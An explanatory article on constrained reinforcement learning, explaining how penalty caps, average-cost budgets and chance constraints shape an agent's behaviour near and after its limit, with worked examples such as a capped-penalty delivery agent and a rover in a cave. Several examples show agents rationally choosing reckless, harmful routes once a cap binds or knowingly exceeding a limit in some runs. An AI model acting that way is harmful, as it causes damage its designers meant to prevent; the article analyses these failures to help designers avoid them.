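# How cost caps, budgets and impact limits change what an AI agent does once the limit is reached

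## Limits in problems where an agent acts many times

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions, such as one that steers a robot across a warehouse or a language model that runs commands to complete a coding task. People who build or deploy agents often limit the damage an agent may cause, the money it may spend, the size of the penalty it can receive, or how much it may change its surroundings. An agent that tries to score well will take the limit into account, so its best course of action can change as it nears the limit and again once it gets there. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

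### The decision process, with and without costs

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The move can be random, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, which is what "Markov" means. For a self-driving taxi, the state would include its position, its passengers and the nearby traffic. The actions would be steering, braking and accelerating, and the reward might be the fare for each finished trip.

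A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A run is one complete sequence of actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total reward over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single number per step can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify when this is true. Constrained problems add a second number at each step, the cost, which measures damage or consumption and is kept separate from the reward. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, the cost is by default 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as running into clutter, and 0 otherwise.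 The total cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps.

The standard treatment is a book by Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It considers a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that optimizes one of them subject to limits on the others. With one reward and one cost, the problem reads:

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d

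The rewards r and costs c are indexed by step, E is the expected value under the agent's policy, and d is a threshold the designer picks. Recent work such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this formulation.

A designer could instead just subtract a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against this. First, a designer may know what accident rate is acceptable but can't tell before training which penalty will produce it. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not keep the agent safe while it is learning.

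They also consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want to the cost function, since somebody still has to write that function and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe. They answer that agents can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that "do not strike a human" will transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling one particular widget.

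### Seven kinds of limit

A threshold on expected total cost is only one way to impose a limit. Here, "budget" means the total cost an agent may incur over a run.

| Limit | Rule | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty cap | The penalty grows with total cost up to a maximum, then stays there | A library fine that stops at the price of the book |
| Average-cost constraint | Expected total cost, judged from the start of the run, must stay below a threshold | A carmaker whose whole fleet must meet an average emissions figure |
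| Per-run constraint | Total cost must stay within the budget in every single run | A yearly radiation dose limit for each hospital worker |
| Budget that ends the run | The agent can act only while some of the budget remains | A company that goes bankrupt |
| Per-step constraint | The cost of each action must stay below a threshold | A speed limit |
| Ceiling on reward | Reward above a set amount does not count | A sales commission that stops at a quota |
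| Bound on impact | A number for how much a plan changes the world, or what anyone can still achieve in it, must stay low | A house-sitter who must leave the house as it was |

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) worked out the relationships among many of the constraints in the research literature. Their survey covers average-cost, per-run and per-step constraints, as well as limits on the time an agent spends in unsafe states and on the probability that it ever enters one. It does not cover penalty caps or reward ceilings, since these change the agent's score without forbidding any policy.

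One of their results is that a per-run constraint is equivalent to a per-step constraint whose threshold shrinks as the agent uses up its budget. The remaining budget, b, starts at d and falls by the cost of each action. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no action costs more than the b left at that moment. The agent has to know b to obey the constraint well, so designers often add b to what the agent observes (a budget-tracking state). The same algebra works for an average-cost constraint, but the threshold at each step is then the *expected* remaining budget, averaged over all the runs the policy might produce, so the costs already incurred in the current run need not matter.

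The chance that an agent ever enters an unsafe state during a run cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per run, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 also keeps the chance below 5%. But a low chance of entering does not guarantee a low expected number. An agent that enters an unsafe state in 1% of runs and stays there for fifty steps each time averages half an unsafe step per run.

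Wachi and colleagues expect constraints that must hold with certainty to give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. *Saute RL* (2022) reports a large gap in safety during training for a simulated car that drives to a goal among hazards. Under a method that targets average cost, the car incurred 13.72 units of cost per run on average, and the 99th percentile was 83. A method built for a per-run constraint reduced the mean to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero, with a slightly lower task score (2.81 against 2.91). The constraint still did not hold in every run, because a mean of 0.22 with at least 99% of runs at zero implies that the remaining runs averaged at least 22 units.

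An average can also hide breaches when runs have different budgets. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, point out that if a single constraint pools all the runs, a policy can exceed the tight budgets and compensate by underspending the generous ones. They therefore give each budget its own constraint.

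### The marginal price of harm

The marginal penalty for harm is how much the agent's score falls if it causes one more unit of harm now. Suppose a taxi driven by an AI agent can take a shortcut that earns 6 in extra fares but scrapes one parked car. If the scrape lowers the agent's score by 8, the best policy avoids the shortcut. If it lowers the score by 4, the best policy takes the shortcut, and if it doesn't lower the score at all, the best policy takes the shortcut however small the extra fare. Penalties for earlier scrapes don't affect this choice, because the agent cannot undo them. The marginal penalty is therefore a much better guide to what an agent will do next than the size of a penalty or budget alone.

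The limits differ in how the penalty for each additional unit of cost changes over a run. If the agent is penalized at a fixed rate of λ per unit, each additional unit always adds λ. If the total penalty is capped at P, each additional unit adds λ until total cost reaches P/λ, and nothing after that.

A per-run constraint gives the agent a reason to save budget even when its reward includes no penalty for using it, because a unit used now is unavailable later. If V(b) is the best expected future reward with b units left, using one unit lowers that reward by V(b) − V(b − 1), which is close to zero when the budget is ample and few steps remain. At b = 0 the rule forbids using any more, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty. After a breach, which can happen by accident, the constraint gives no guidance because it treats every run over budget as equally unacceptable. The agent's incentive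 then depends on whatever the designer has added for that case.

A budget that ends the run deters the agent because stopping would lose it future reward, so the deterrent weakens as the horizon approaches. A per-step constraint doesn't depend on past violations, so a speed limit applies in the same way after ten violations as before the first. A ceiling on reward limits what the agent can gain by causing harm. Once the taxi has earned all the fares that count toward its reward, it gains nothing from the shortcut, and even a tiny penalty for harm is enough to deter it.

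A limit is binding when the agent has reached it or when it changes which action is best. If a taxi scrapes two cars a year under its best policy, it will drive the same way with a budget of ten scrapes a year as with no budget.

Designers often cap a penalty to keep successful runs scoring above failed ones. *My FAULT* (2026), a training method in which language-model agents diagnose their own mistakes, sets the penalty for a run at min(λS, ηΔR), where S is a score for the run, λ is a multiplier, ΔR is the gap in reward between success and failure, and η is a fraction below one. In the part of the overall score that includes this penalty, any successful run beats any failed run on the same task by at least (1 − η)ΔR, however large S becomes. Runs that have reached the cap receive equal penalties. Similarly, Lamb and colleagues capped one of their penalties at 1.0 so that an agent that solves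 the task over budget never scores below one that fails within budget.

### A fixed price, tuned to meet an average

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, as in an ordinary decision process, and a second procedure looks for the λ at which the average comes out right. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, analyzed this approach for expected total cost. In symbols, with J_r and J_c for expected total reward and cost:

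max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_r − λ(J_c − d)

OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance, high enough pay per trip can make reckless driving worthwhile. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car's collisions fall to that rate.

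*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the usual update for λ, the penalty per unit of cost. The new λ is the old λ plus a step size times (J_c − d), or zero if that would be negative, where J_c is the agent's average cost and d is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25, the step size is 0.02 and λ starts at 1. If the agent's average cost is 60, λ rises to 1.7. If the average then drops to 35, λ rises to 1.9, and if it drops to 20, λ falls to 1.8. When the process settles, either the average cost is at the threshold or λ has fallen to zero because the limit was not binding.

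The penalty per unit of harm, λ, stays fixed within a run, so the agent receives the same penalty for the hundredth unit as for the first, whatever it has done before. However, a limit on average harm does not by itself determine what an agent should do midway through a run that has gone badly.

The method works in practice but reduces performance. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks and scaled the results so that PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs, scored 1 on every measure. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty cut the excess over the cost threshold to 0.026, but its reward fell to 0.24. Constrained Policy Optimization, which computes a new penalty at every update, had a higher reward of 0.784 but a larger excess of 0.593.

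According to OmniSafe, the agent may earn little reward if the penalty weight's starting value or step size is too large, and may break the constraint if they are too small. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found another problem. Because the update rule responds only to the accumulated sum of past violations, the weight overshoots and oscillates, and the agent violates the constraint during training. They used a method from control engineering to make the weight also respond to the current violation and its rate of change.

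Even a perfectly tuned penalty on cost can fail to determine the right policy. Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example, adapted here with convenient numbers. In three runs out of four, the agent starts on the left, where it can stay and gain nothing, or move right, which earns 1 and costs 1. The designer allows an average cost of 0.25 per run, so the best policy is to move one time in three (0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25). If the penalty per unit of cost is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the agent never moves. At exactly 1, moving and staying score the same, so moving one time in three scores no better than any other mixture.

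*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them, and no fixed set of penalty weights makes it do so. The paper's solution is to let the robot observe the current weights and to keep adjusting them while it operates, so that the penalty for neglecting a region rises until the robot goes there. The paper proves that the robot then meets the requirements on average over the long run with probability one, but this does not bound what happens in any given hour.

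### Harm, resources and the available evidence

The formulas above work for any cost, whether it represents harm or resource use. A harm cost measures damage. A resource cost measures the use of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), tool calls, steps or money, which need not hurt anyone. One problem can contain both. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) treats an agent with limited fuel and bounded risk, and adds a running total of each to its state. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a limit on the whole run suitable for energy use and a per-step limit indispensable for avoiding accidents.

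Lamb and colleagues, like most recent experimenters with language-model agents, set limits on resources rather than on harm. Software outside the agent can enforce a resource budget by stopping the run, but stopping the run does not undo an injury. An agent that keeps to its token budget has shown that it can track an allowance and plan around it, but not whether it would hold back from harm under a similar limit.

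Evidence about how agents behave at a limit comes in four forms, including proofs and simulations. Proofs concern ideal agents. For example, *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) derives when an agent that maximizes total reward will gamble or play safe because an empty budget ends the run. Such a proof establishes the incentive a limit creates, but a trained system may never discover that incentive. Simulations test whether it does. The experimenter knows the true cost of every step and can repeat the run at will, but the harms are simulated, such as a collision with a virtual vase, and the Safety Gym figures show that the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the constraint.

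Tests of language models examine the kind of system that people now deploy, but a model may respond to the wording of a budget, or to habits from its training, without weighing any reward. Only the field data on people and firms involve real injuries and real money. However, a firm whose fine has stopped growing still has a reputation to protect and employees with consciences, so its restraint is weak evidence that an agent whose only incentive is its score would also show restraint.

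## Penalties that stop growing, and why further harm becomes free

A penalty cap is the easiest of these limits to analyze, because the whole rule sits inside the agent's score. Let R be the total reward for a run and H the total harm. The designer charges p for each unit of harm, up to a maximum of K, so the agent tries to maximize the expected value of

R − min(pH, K)

The penalty reaches the cap at K/p units of harm.

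### What one more unit costs

Suppose the agent is partway through a run. It has caused h units of harm so far and will cause F more if it keeps to its plan, where F is usually uncertain. Harm comes in whole units and K/p is a whole number. Now add one extra unit. If the total h + F would have ended below K/p, the penalty goes up by p. If the total would have reached K/p anyway, the penalty stays the same. Averaging over the two cases gives the marginal price of harm:

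marginal price = p × Pr(h + F < K/p)

Once h reaches K/p, the probability of ending the run below the cap is zero, and so is the expected added penalty for another unit of harm. But this added penalty can be low long before that. An agent that has caused no harm yet, but has a 90% chance of ending the run at the cap, loses on average only a tenth of p for the next unit.

The formula assumes the agent keeps the same plan after the extra unit, but the agent might change it. Even then, the formula gives bounds on the drop in the best achievable score. The drop is at most p times the probability under the plan that was best before the extra unit, and at least p times the probability under the plan that is best after it. If the two plans are the same, the formula is exact.

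Health economists use the same formula for patients. Under an insurance deductible, a patient pays for care up to a set amount each year and the insurer pays for the rest, so the patient's yearly bill stops growing at that amount, like a capped penalty. Phelps, Keeler and Newhouse modeled such a patient in *Deductibles and the Demand for Medical Care Services* (1977) and found that the perceived price of care falls as spending approaches the deductible. In *Shifted deductibles for high risks* (2009), van Kleef, van de Ven and van Vliet define the effective price as the listed price times the probability of not exceeding the deductible. They quote an example in which a patient has a 25% chance of reaching a yearly spending maximum, so a $20 visit effectively costs $15.

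That probability depends on how much care the patient has already used, how many days remain in the year and how ill the patient is. Someone with a chronic disease who is certain to exceed the deductible faces an effective price of zero from the first day. For such patients, Van Kleef and colleagues propose starting the deductible at a higher level of spending, where they are less sure in advance that they will pass it. From the records of 36,408 people insured in the Netherlands, they estimated that a 1,000-euro deductible should start beyond 1,200 euros of spending for the riskiest tenth. Lin and Sacks (2016), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand*, found that hitting the spending maximum in a randomized insurance experiment affected people's monthly use of care, so patients do seem to notice when the price reaches zero.

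For an agent, the corresponding quantities are the harm it has already done, the steps left in the run, and the harm the rest of the task will probably cause anyway.

### Ten jobs under a cap of 150

Consider an agent that makes deliveries and can choose among three routes for each job. The price of harm is 50 per unit.

| Route | Reward | Harm | Score per job with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0 | 60 |
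| Fast | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Reckless | 105 | 20 | −895 |

With no cap, the careful route is best for every job, so it is best for a run of any length. If the total penalty is capped at 150, the agent reaches the cap after three units of harm, which is less than a single reckless job causes.

| Jobs in the run | All careful | All fast | All reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | −45 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
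| 3 | 180 | 150 | 165 |
| 4 | 240 | 250 | 270 |
| 10 | 600 | 850 | 900 |

The agent's best plan is either careful throughout or reckless throughout. If a plan reaches three units of harm, the agent scores most by making every job reckless, because the penalty stays the same and a reckless job has the highest reward, 105. If a plan stays below three units, each fast job in it scores 10 less than a careful one. Compared with being careful throughout, being reckless throughout earns an extra 45 per job and incurs a single penalty of 150. It therefore scores higher when 45n > 150, where n is the number of jobs, so the agent chooses it for four or more jobs. Over ten jobs, it scores 900 and causes 200 units of harm.

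The agent with ten jobs takes the reckless route on the first one. It has caused no harm yet and the listed penalty is still 50, but the rest of its plan will exceed the cap anyway, so harm on this job adds nothing to its total penalty. An operator watching for a change in behavior when the agent reaches its limit would see none, because the agent behaved this way from the start.

The effect also depends heavily on the length of the run. To keep the careful route best over n jobs, the cap has to exceed 45n, which is 450 for ten jobs and 4,500 for a hundred. An operator could instead split the ten jobs into runs of at most three, each with its own cap of 150, which would keep the careful route best in every run. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) argues more generally against using penalties to handle norm violations, because if reward is unbounded, nothing guarantees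 that the agent will never find a violation worthwhile. Its own agent compares actions by expected violations first and by reward only afterward. A fixed cap can cause this problem even when the reward for each job is modest, because total reward grows with the number of jobs and the maximum penalty does not. Without a cap, the penalty in this example grows along with the reward, and the careful route stays best however long the run is.

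After accidental harm, the reckless route becomes the best choice with fewer jobs left. After one unit of harm, the agent can lose only another 100 in penalties, and the reckless route is best if at least three jobs are left. After two units, two remaining jobs are enough. After three units, the agent has already lost the full 150, so it compares only the rewards of 60, 100 and 105 and picks the reckless route even for a single remaining job.

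The mere risk of an accident can be enough to make an agent reckless. Suppose that over a run of three jobs careful driving scores 180 and reckless driving 165, and that there is a 20% chance that something outside the agent's control will cause three units of harm at the end of the run. The expected score for careful driving falls to 150, while the reckless score stays at 165 because its penalty is already at the maximum. Any chance above 10% makes reckless driving the better plan. Under a cap, an agent has less reason to be careful if it works in a hazardous place or if its operator wrongly blames it for other people's accidents.

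Once the cap is reached, the size of the harm also stops affecting the agent's choice. A reckless job earns 5 more than a fast one and causes 19 more units of harm, but the extra harm no longer lowers the score. The agent would still score higher with the reckless job if it caused 20,000 units. Over ten jobs, the agent loses 150 for 200 units of harm, which is 0.75 per unit instead of the 50 the designer intended.

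A trained agent may not discover this. Starting from ten careful jobs, switching one to the fast route lowers the score from 600 to 590, a second switch lowers it to 580 and a third to 570. The fourth raises it to 610. The initial drop is larger with reckless jobs, since one reckless job among nine careful ones scores 495, and the agent needs four in the same run to beat 600. A learning algorithm that makes small changes and keeps those that help could settle on careful driving. An agent that plans well or explores widely will find that ten reckless jobs score 900. Careful behavior in training is therefore weak evidence that a capped penalty is adequate, particularly if a more capable agent will later be scored the same way.

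### Limits on the probability of a bad run

A designer can also skip the price and limit how often things go badly. A chance constraint requires that

Pr(H > d) ≤ δ

where d is the budget and δ is a small probability such as 5%. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jung, Cho and colleagues show that this is the same as a constraint on a quantile, the level that total cost stays within in a given share of runs. Keeping the chance of exceeding d at or below 5% means keeping the 95th percentile of total cost at or below d. In finance this percentile goes by the name value at risk.

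Chance constraints can rule out dangerous behavior that a constraint on average cost allows. Jung and colleagues describe a car with two paths to its goal, one of which has a lower average cost but a longer tail of very costly trips. A constraint on the average favors that path even if the trips in its tail are catastrophic. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) gives an example with two stages, each of which costs 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average total is 1 whether one coin flip decides both stages or each stage has its own flip, but the total exceeds 1 half the time with a shared flip and a quarter of the time with separate flips.

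However, a chance constraint records only whether a run broke the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) writes this as an indicator that equals 1 if total cost exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a violation. Suppose a designer enforces the constraint with a fixed penalty λ, and the agent maximizes R − λ × indicator. One more unit of harm then increases the expected penalty by λ times the probability that the run would otherwise end exactly at the limit, d. This increase is zero for a run that is sure to finish well under the limit, large for one that is likely to end right at it, and zero again for one that is sure to finish over it. The capped penalty, by contrast, grows with every unit of harm below the cap.

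In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) check whether a policy is safe enough with an algorithm that has the same flat region. They add the remaining budget to the agent's state as a whole number, and set it to −1 as soon as the agent overspends by any amount. They then work backward from the end of the run to find the probability of a violation from each state. From any state with a budget of −1, that probability is 1 under every policy, so the agent's actions can no longer affect its compliance and only reward distinguishes them.

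In the delivery example, an agent that is allowed to exceed three units of harm in 5% of runs does best by being reckless throughout those runs and staying within three units in the others. The reckless runs then cause more than three-quarters of all the harm.

Basak and Shapiro proved a similar result for investors in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001). Their investor maximizes the expected utility of final wealth, but must keep the probability of ending below some floor at or under a set level. The best strategy is to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst ones, with a total probability equal to the permitted level, uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure against. In those outcomes, the investor loses more than one with no risk limit, because some of the money went to protecting against moderate losses. Basak and Shapiro suggest limiting the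 expected size of losses instead. Their proof assumes an idealized market in which an investor can buy protection against any outcome, so a limit may not make the worst cases worse for agents generally. The reason for the result does carry over, since a rule that only counts violations penalizes a large violation no more than a small one.

Chance constraints and fixed penalties both give every violation the same weight, whatever its size, but they are still different rules. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for chance-constrained problems, includes a simple decision problem in which no fixed penalty for failure produces the optimal policy. Similarly, in the earlier two-state example, no penalty per unit of cost led to the right mixture of actions.

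Whether that is a flaw depends on what the cost measures. Kim and Jang recommend limiting the frequency of overruns when an overrun is an administrative event that has about the same consequences whatever its size, such as a maintenance crew exceeding its allotted hours. When harm grows with the overrun, as with cumulative exposure to something dangerous, they recommend limiting the average cost of the worst runs, known as conditional value at risk. By this standard, a chance constraint suits many resource budgets but is a poor fit for most harms. Jung and colleagues, however, argue that a company developing self-driving cars needs the quantile because it has to guarantee a probability of accidents. That is reasonable if all the accidents are about equally bad, but this kind of constraint would treat a dented bumper and a pile-up alike if both exceeded the threshold.

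Many training methods do not use the exact constraint because it is hard to learn from when the agent is fairly safe and the indicator is rarely 1. With a violation probability of 2%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains only about 20 violations to learn from. Tangri and Calliess tested a method based on the indicator in three simulated tasks, with a target of at most 2% violations, and its violation rates settled at 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Their own method replaces the indicator with a stricter condition on the mean and variance of total cost. Its rates settled at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, though with much less reward in two of the tasks. A huge overrun raises the variance far more than a small one, so the size of the harm matters again under this condition.

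*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and aerial robots, also uses a stricter substitute for the exact constraint. It adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to a total for each unsafe step and subtracts δ/(T + 1) for each safe one, where T + 1 is the number of steps. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, and so the chance of any, at or below δ. After a robot's first unsafe step, each further one still adds to the total. These substitutes exist to make training easier or more reliable, and the continuing penalty on harm is a side effect. Using a better optimizer to solve the exact constraint would remove that penalty.

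### The case for caps

Caps solve problems in training by limiting extreme scores. In the delivery example, ten reckless jobs with no cap score 1,050 − 10,000 = −8,950, while ten careful ones score 600. Many training algorithms include a critic, a component that learns to predict the agent's future score, and a few runs with scores as low as −8,950 can account for most of its prediction error. With the cap, all the scores in the ten-job table lie between 600 and 900.

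Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give evidence for bounding the reward when training language models on human preferences. They prove that bounding the reward also bounds the variance of the total score. A model trained on the unbounded reward had a win rate of 0.1% against its own starting point in a standard comparison, after an adjustment for length. With a reward that follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, the win rate was 70.8%. But the kind of bound mattered, since clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of zero.

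These experiments tested a bounded reward for good answers, not a bounded penalty for harm. For the delivery agent, reckless work would still score higher under an S-shaped penalty. With any penalty capped at 150, ten reckless jobs score at least 900, while ten careful jobs score at most 600. An unsafe agent also learns little from a flat penalty. If it causes 200 units of harm early in training and then learns to cause 100, its penalty stays at 150, so the improvement doesn't raise its score.

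Some designers cap penalties to keep outcomes in the right order. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write small web applications. An application that fails when it runs scores 0.1, and one that runs scores 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P), where P is the sum of penalties for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. An application that runs therefore always scores above one that crashes, however many requirements it misses. Once P reaches the cap, further defects don't lower the score. That seems acceptable here, since the number of requirements is limited and the worst result is a useless web page. The trained model's pass rate on one benchmark rose by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%. The same formula would be much more dangerous for an agent whose defects could injure people.

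Bounded liability is a less convincing reason for capping a penalty. An investor who can lose only a fixed amount may fund a risky venture that benefits everyone, and an operator might similarly want to know the most that a run can cost. But capping the penalty in an agent's score at 150 doesn't reduce what the operator owes for 200 units of damage, and in this example the cap is why the agent does the damage. If the law also capped what the operator owed, the operator would have the same incentive as the agent, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

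The remaining argument is that uncapped penalties make agents too cautious, and designers do face a trade-off between caution and performance. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a path planner tested with fixed failure penalties of 1, 10 and 100. Larger penalties gave safer but longer paths. When the penalty was smaller than the saving from a shortcut, the planner went straight through an obstacle.

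A cap is a bad way to make that trade-off, though. If the delivery agent seems too cautious, the designer can lower the penalty per unit of harm from 50 to 30 and leave the total uncapped. The fast route then scores 70 per job, against 60 for the careful route and −495 for the reckless one. Over ten jobs, the agent earns 1,000 in rewards and causes 10 units of harm. With the cap, it earns only 50 more and causes 200 units. Any uncapped penalty between about 0.27 and 40 per unit makes the fast route best, so the designer can avoid the reckless route without knowing the right penalty very precisely.

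A cap is harmless if it is larger than anything the agent could gain by ignoring harm, but accidents make this hard to guarantee. Suppose the designer raises the cap to 500 for the ten-job run. The agent starts out careful, because being reckless would gain it 450 but add 500 in penalties. If the first job goes wrong and causes two units of harm, the agent can lose only another 400 in penalties, while being reckless on the other nine jobs would gain it 405. It is then reckless for the rest of the run. To prevent this, the designer would have to add 50 to the cap for every unit of harm that accidents might cause, which requires knowing in advance how bad the accidents could be.

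## Limits on average cost, and plans that break them midway

Under an average-cost constraint, additional harm always counts, whereas under a capped penalty it stops counting once the cap is reached. But the constraint limits the plan's average harm over everything that might happen, as judged at the start of the run. Once the agent is partway through and has seen some of what did happen, the rest of its plan may lead to much more harm than the limit seems to allow.

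### Bellman's principle and Haviv's exception

Most methods for planning over many steps rely on Bellman's principle of optimality. If a plan is best from the starting state, the rest of it is also best from every state it can lead to. For example, if the fastest route from Paris to Rome passes through Milan, its last part is the fastest route from Milan to Rome. With V(x) for the best expected future reward from state x, the principle reads:

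V(x) = max over actions a of { r(x, a) + E[V(next state)] }

A planner can therefore work backward from the end of the run and find the best action in each state, regardless of how the agent got there.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found that a limit on average cost can break this principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his example. An agent enters one of three regions and can never leave it. With probability 1/2, it goes straight to region 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y and chooses between region 2, which earns $10 per step, and region 3, which earns $20 per step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

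Choosing region 3 would bring that share to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the agent has to choose region 2. But an agent that started at y could choose region 3, since 10% is within the limit, and would earn twice as much, so the plan that was best from the start is no longer best once the agent is at y.

In this case, the agent is more careful at y than the limit seems to require, because of harm in a region it can no longer reach. The same calculation can also make an agent less careful.

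### A rover in a cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a rover has to cross a cave. Rocks damage its wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. The rover can commit to tunnel B at the start, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. Or it can head for tunnel A, which has a reward of 12 and a 50% chance of being rocky. On the way to A, it gets a sensor reading that is correct 80% of the time, and it can still turn away after the reading.

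Half of the readings indicate rocks. After such a reading, tunnel A has an 80% chance of being rocky, so its expected cost is 8. After a clear reading, the chance is 20% and the expected cost is 2. If the rover takes tunnel A regardless of the reading, its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which just meets the limit. Tunnel A's reward of 12 is higher than tunnel B's 10, so this is the best plan.

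Suppose the reading indicates rocks. The rover has caused no damage yet and could still take tunnel B at an expected cost within the limit, but it drives into tunnel A at an expected cost of 8.

Ho and colleagues use the term "stochastic self-destruction" for this behavior, in which the agent knowingly exceeds the limit in a random half of its runs to gain reward. They attribute it to how the problem is set up, so a better algorithm would not remove it. The limit doesn't restrain the rover at all in this example, since the best plan still had a reward of 12 and a cost of 5 when they raised the limit to 1,000.

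A rover that replanned after the bad reading, with its limit of 5 still unused, would turn to tunnel B. But replanning is a poor substitute for a plan that accounts for the limit from the beginning. In simulations, a rover that replanned at every step earned an average reward of only 6.12, while committing to tunnel B at the start would have earned 10. The rover kept heading for tunnel A because it expected a reward of 12 there, then turned away after about half of the readings, when tunnel B was no longer worth much.

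### How low-harm branches pay for high-harm ones

A capped penalty could lead to the same choice for a different reason. An agent past its cap gets the same penalty whether the tunnel costs 8 or 800. Under the average-cost constraint, the size of the harm still matters. If the expected cost after a bad reading were 9 instead of 8, the plan would average 5.5, which is over the limit, and the rover could not use it. The rover can accept a cost of 8 after a bad reading only because the cost after a clear one is so low.

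For any point in the plan where chance sends the agent one way or another, the effective limit in one branch is

(d − expected cost from everything outside the branch) ÷ probability of the branch

where d is the original limit and the expected cost outside the branch already includes the probabilities of the other branches. After a bad reading in the cave, the effective limit is (5 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 8. At state y in Haviv's example, it is (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%) ÷ 0.5 = 5%.

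Because of the division by probability, the constraint can allow a great deal of harm in unlikely situations. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who buys a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of winning and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If they lose, they will be broke 20% of the time, or 40% if they buy a yacht. If they win, they can save the money or squander it. Losing without buying a yacht contributes 0.95 × 20% = 19% to the average, which leaves 11% for the winning branch. Dividing that by 0.05 gives an effective limit of 220% for a winner. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so a winner may do anything, and the best plan is to squander the money.

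Other limits that apply only to the whole run can have stranger effects. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, consider a limit on the variance of total cost. One plan costs 0 or 10 in the first step, with equal probability, and 10 in the second. Its total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to use a plan that always costs 20 in total. When the first step costs nothing, the agent deliberately incurs a cost of 20 in the second to keep the total from varying.

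### Is the plan still optimal?

Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle still holds in a modified form. They prove that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at each state it reaches if the limit is replaced by that state's effective limit. At y, the agent is solving a problem with a limit of 5%, so choosing region 2 isn't a mistake. They also show that if a fixed price on cost supports the original plan, the same price supports the rest of it from every state along the way. The marginal price of harm therefore stays the same throughout the run, as it does under the Lagrangian method.

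This shows that the agent is consistent but doesn't make it safe. The effective limit after a bad reading is 8 because of what the rover would have done after a clear one. An operator who set a limit of 5 and can see the bad reading has no reason to accept 8 instead. Chong and colleagues doubt that their result would satisfy Haviv, and they find the concern legitimate. They cite the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's standard that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen.

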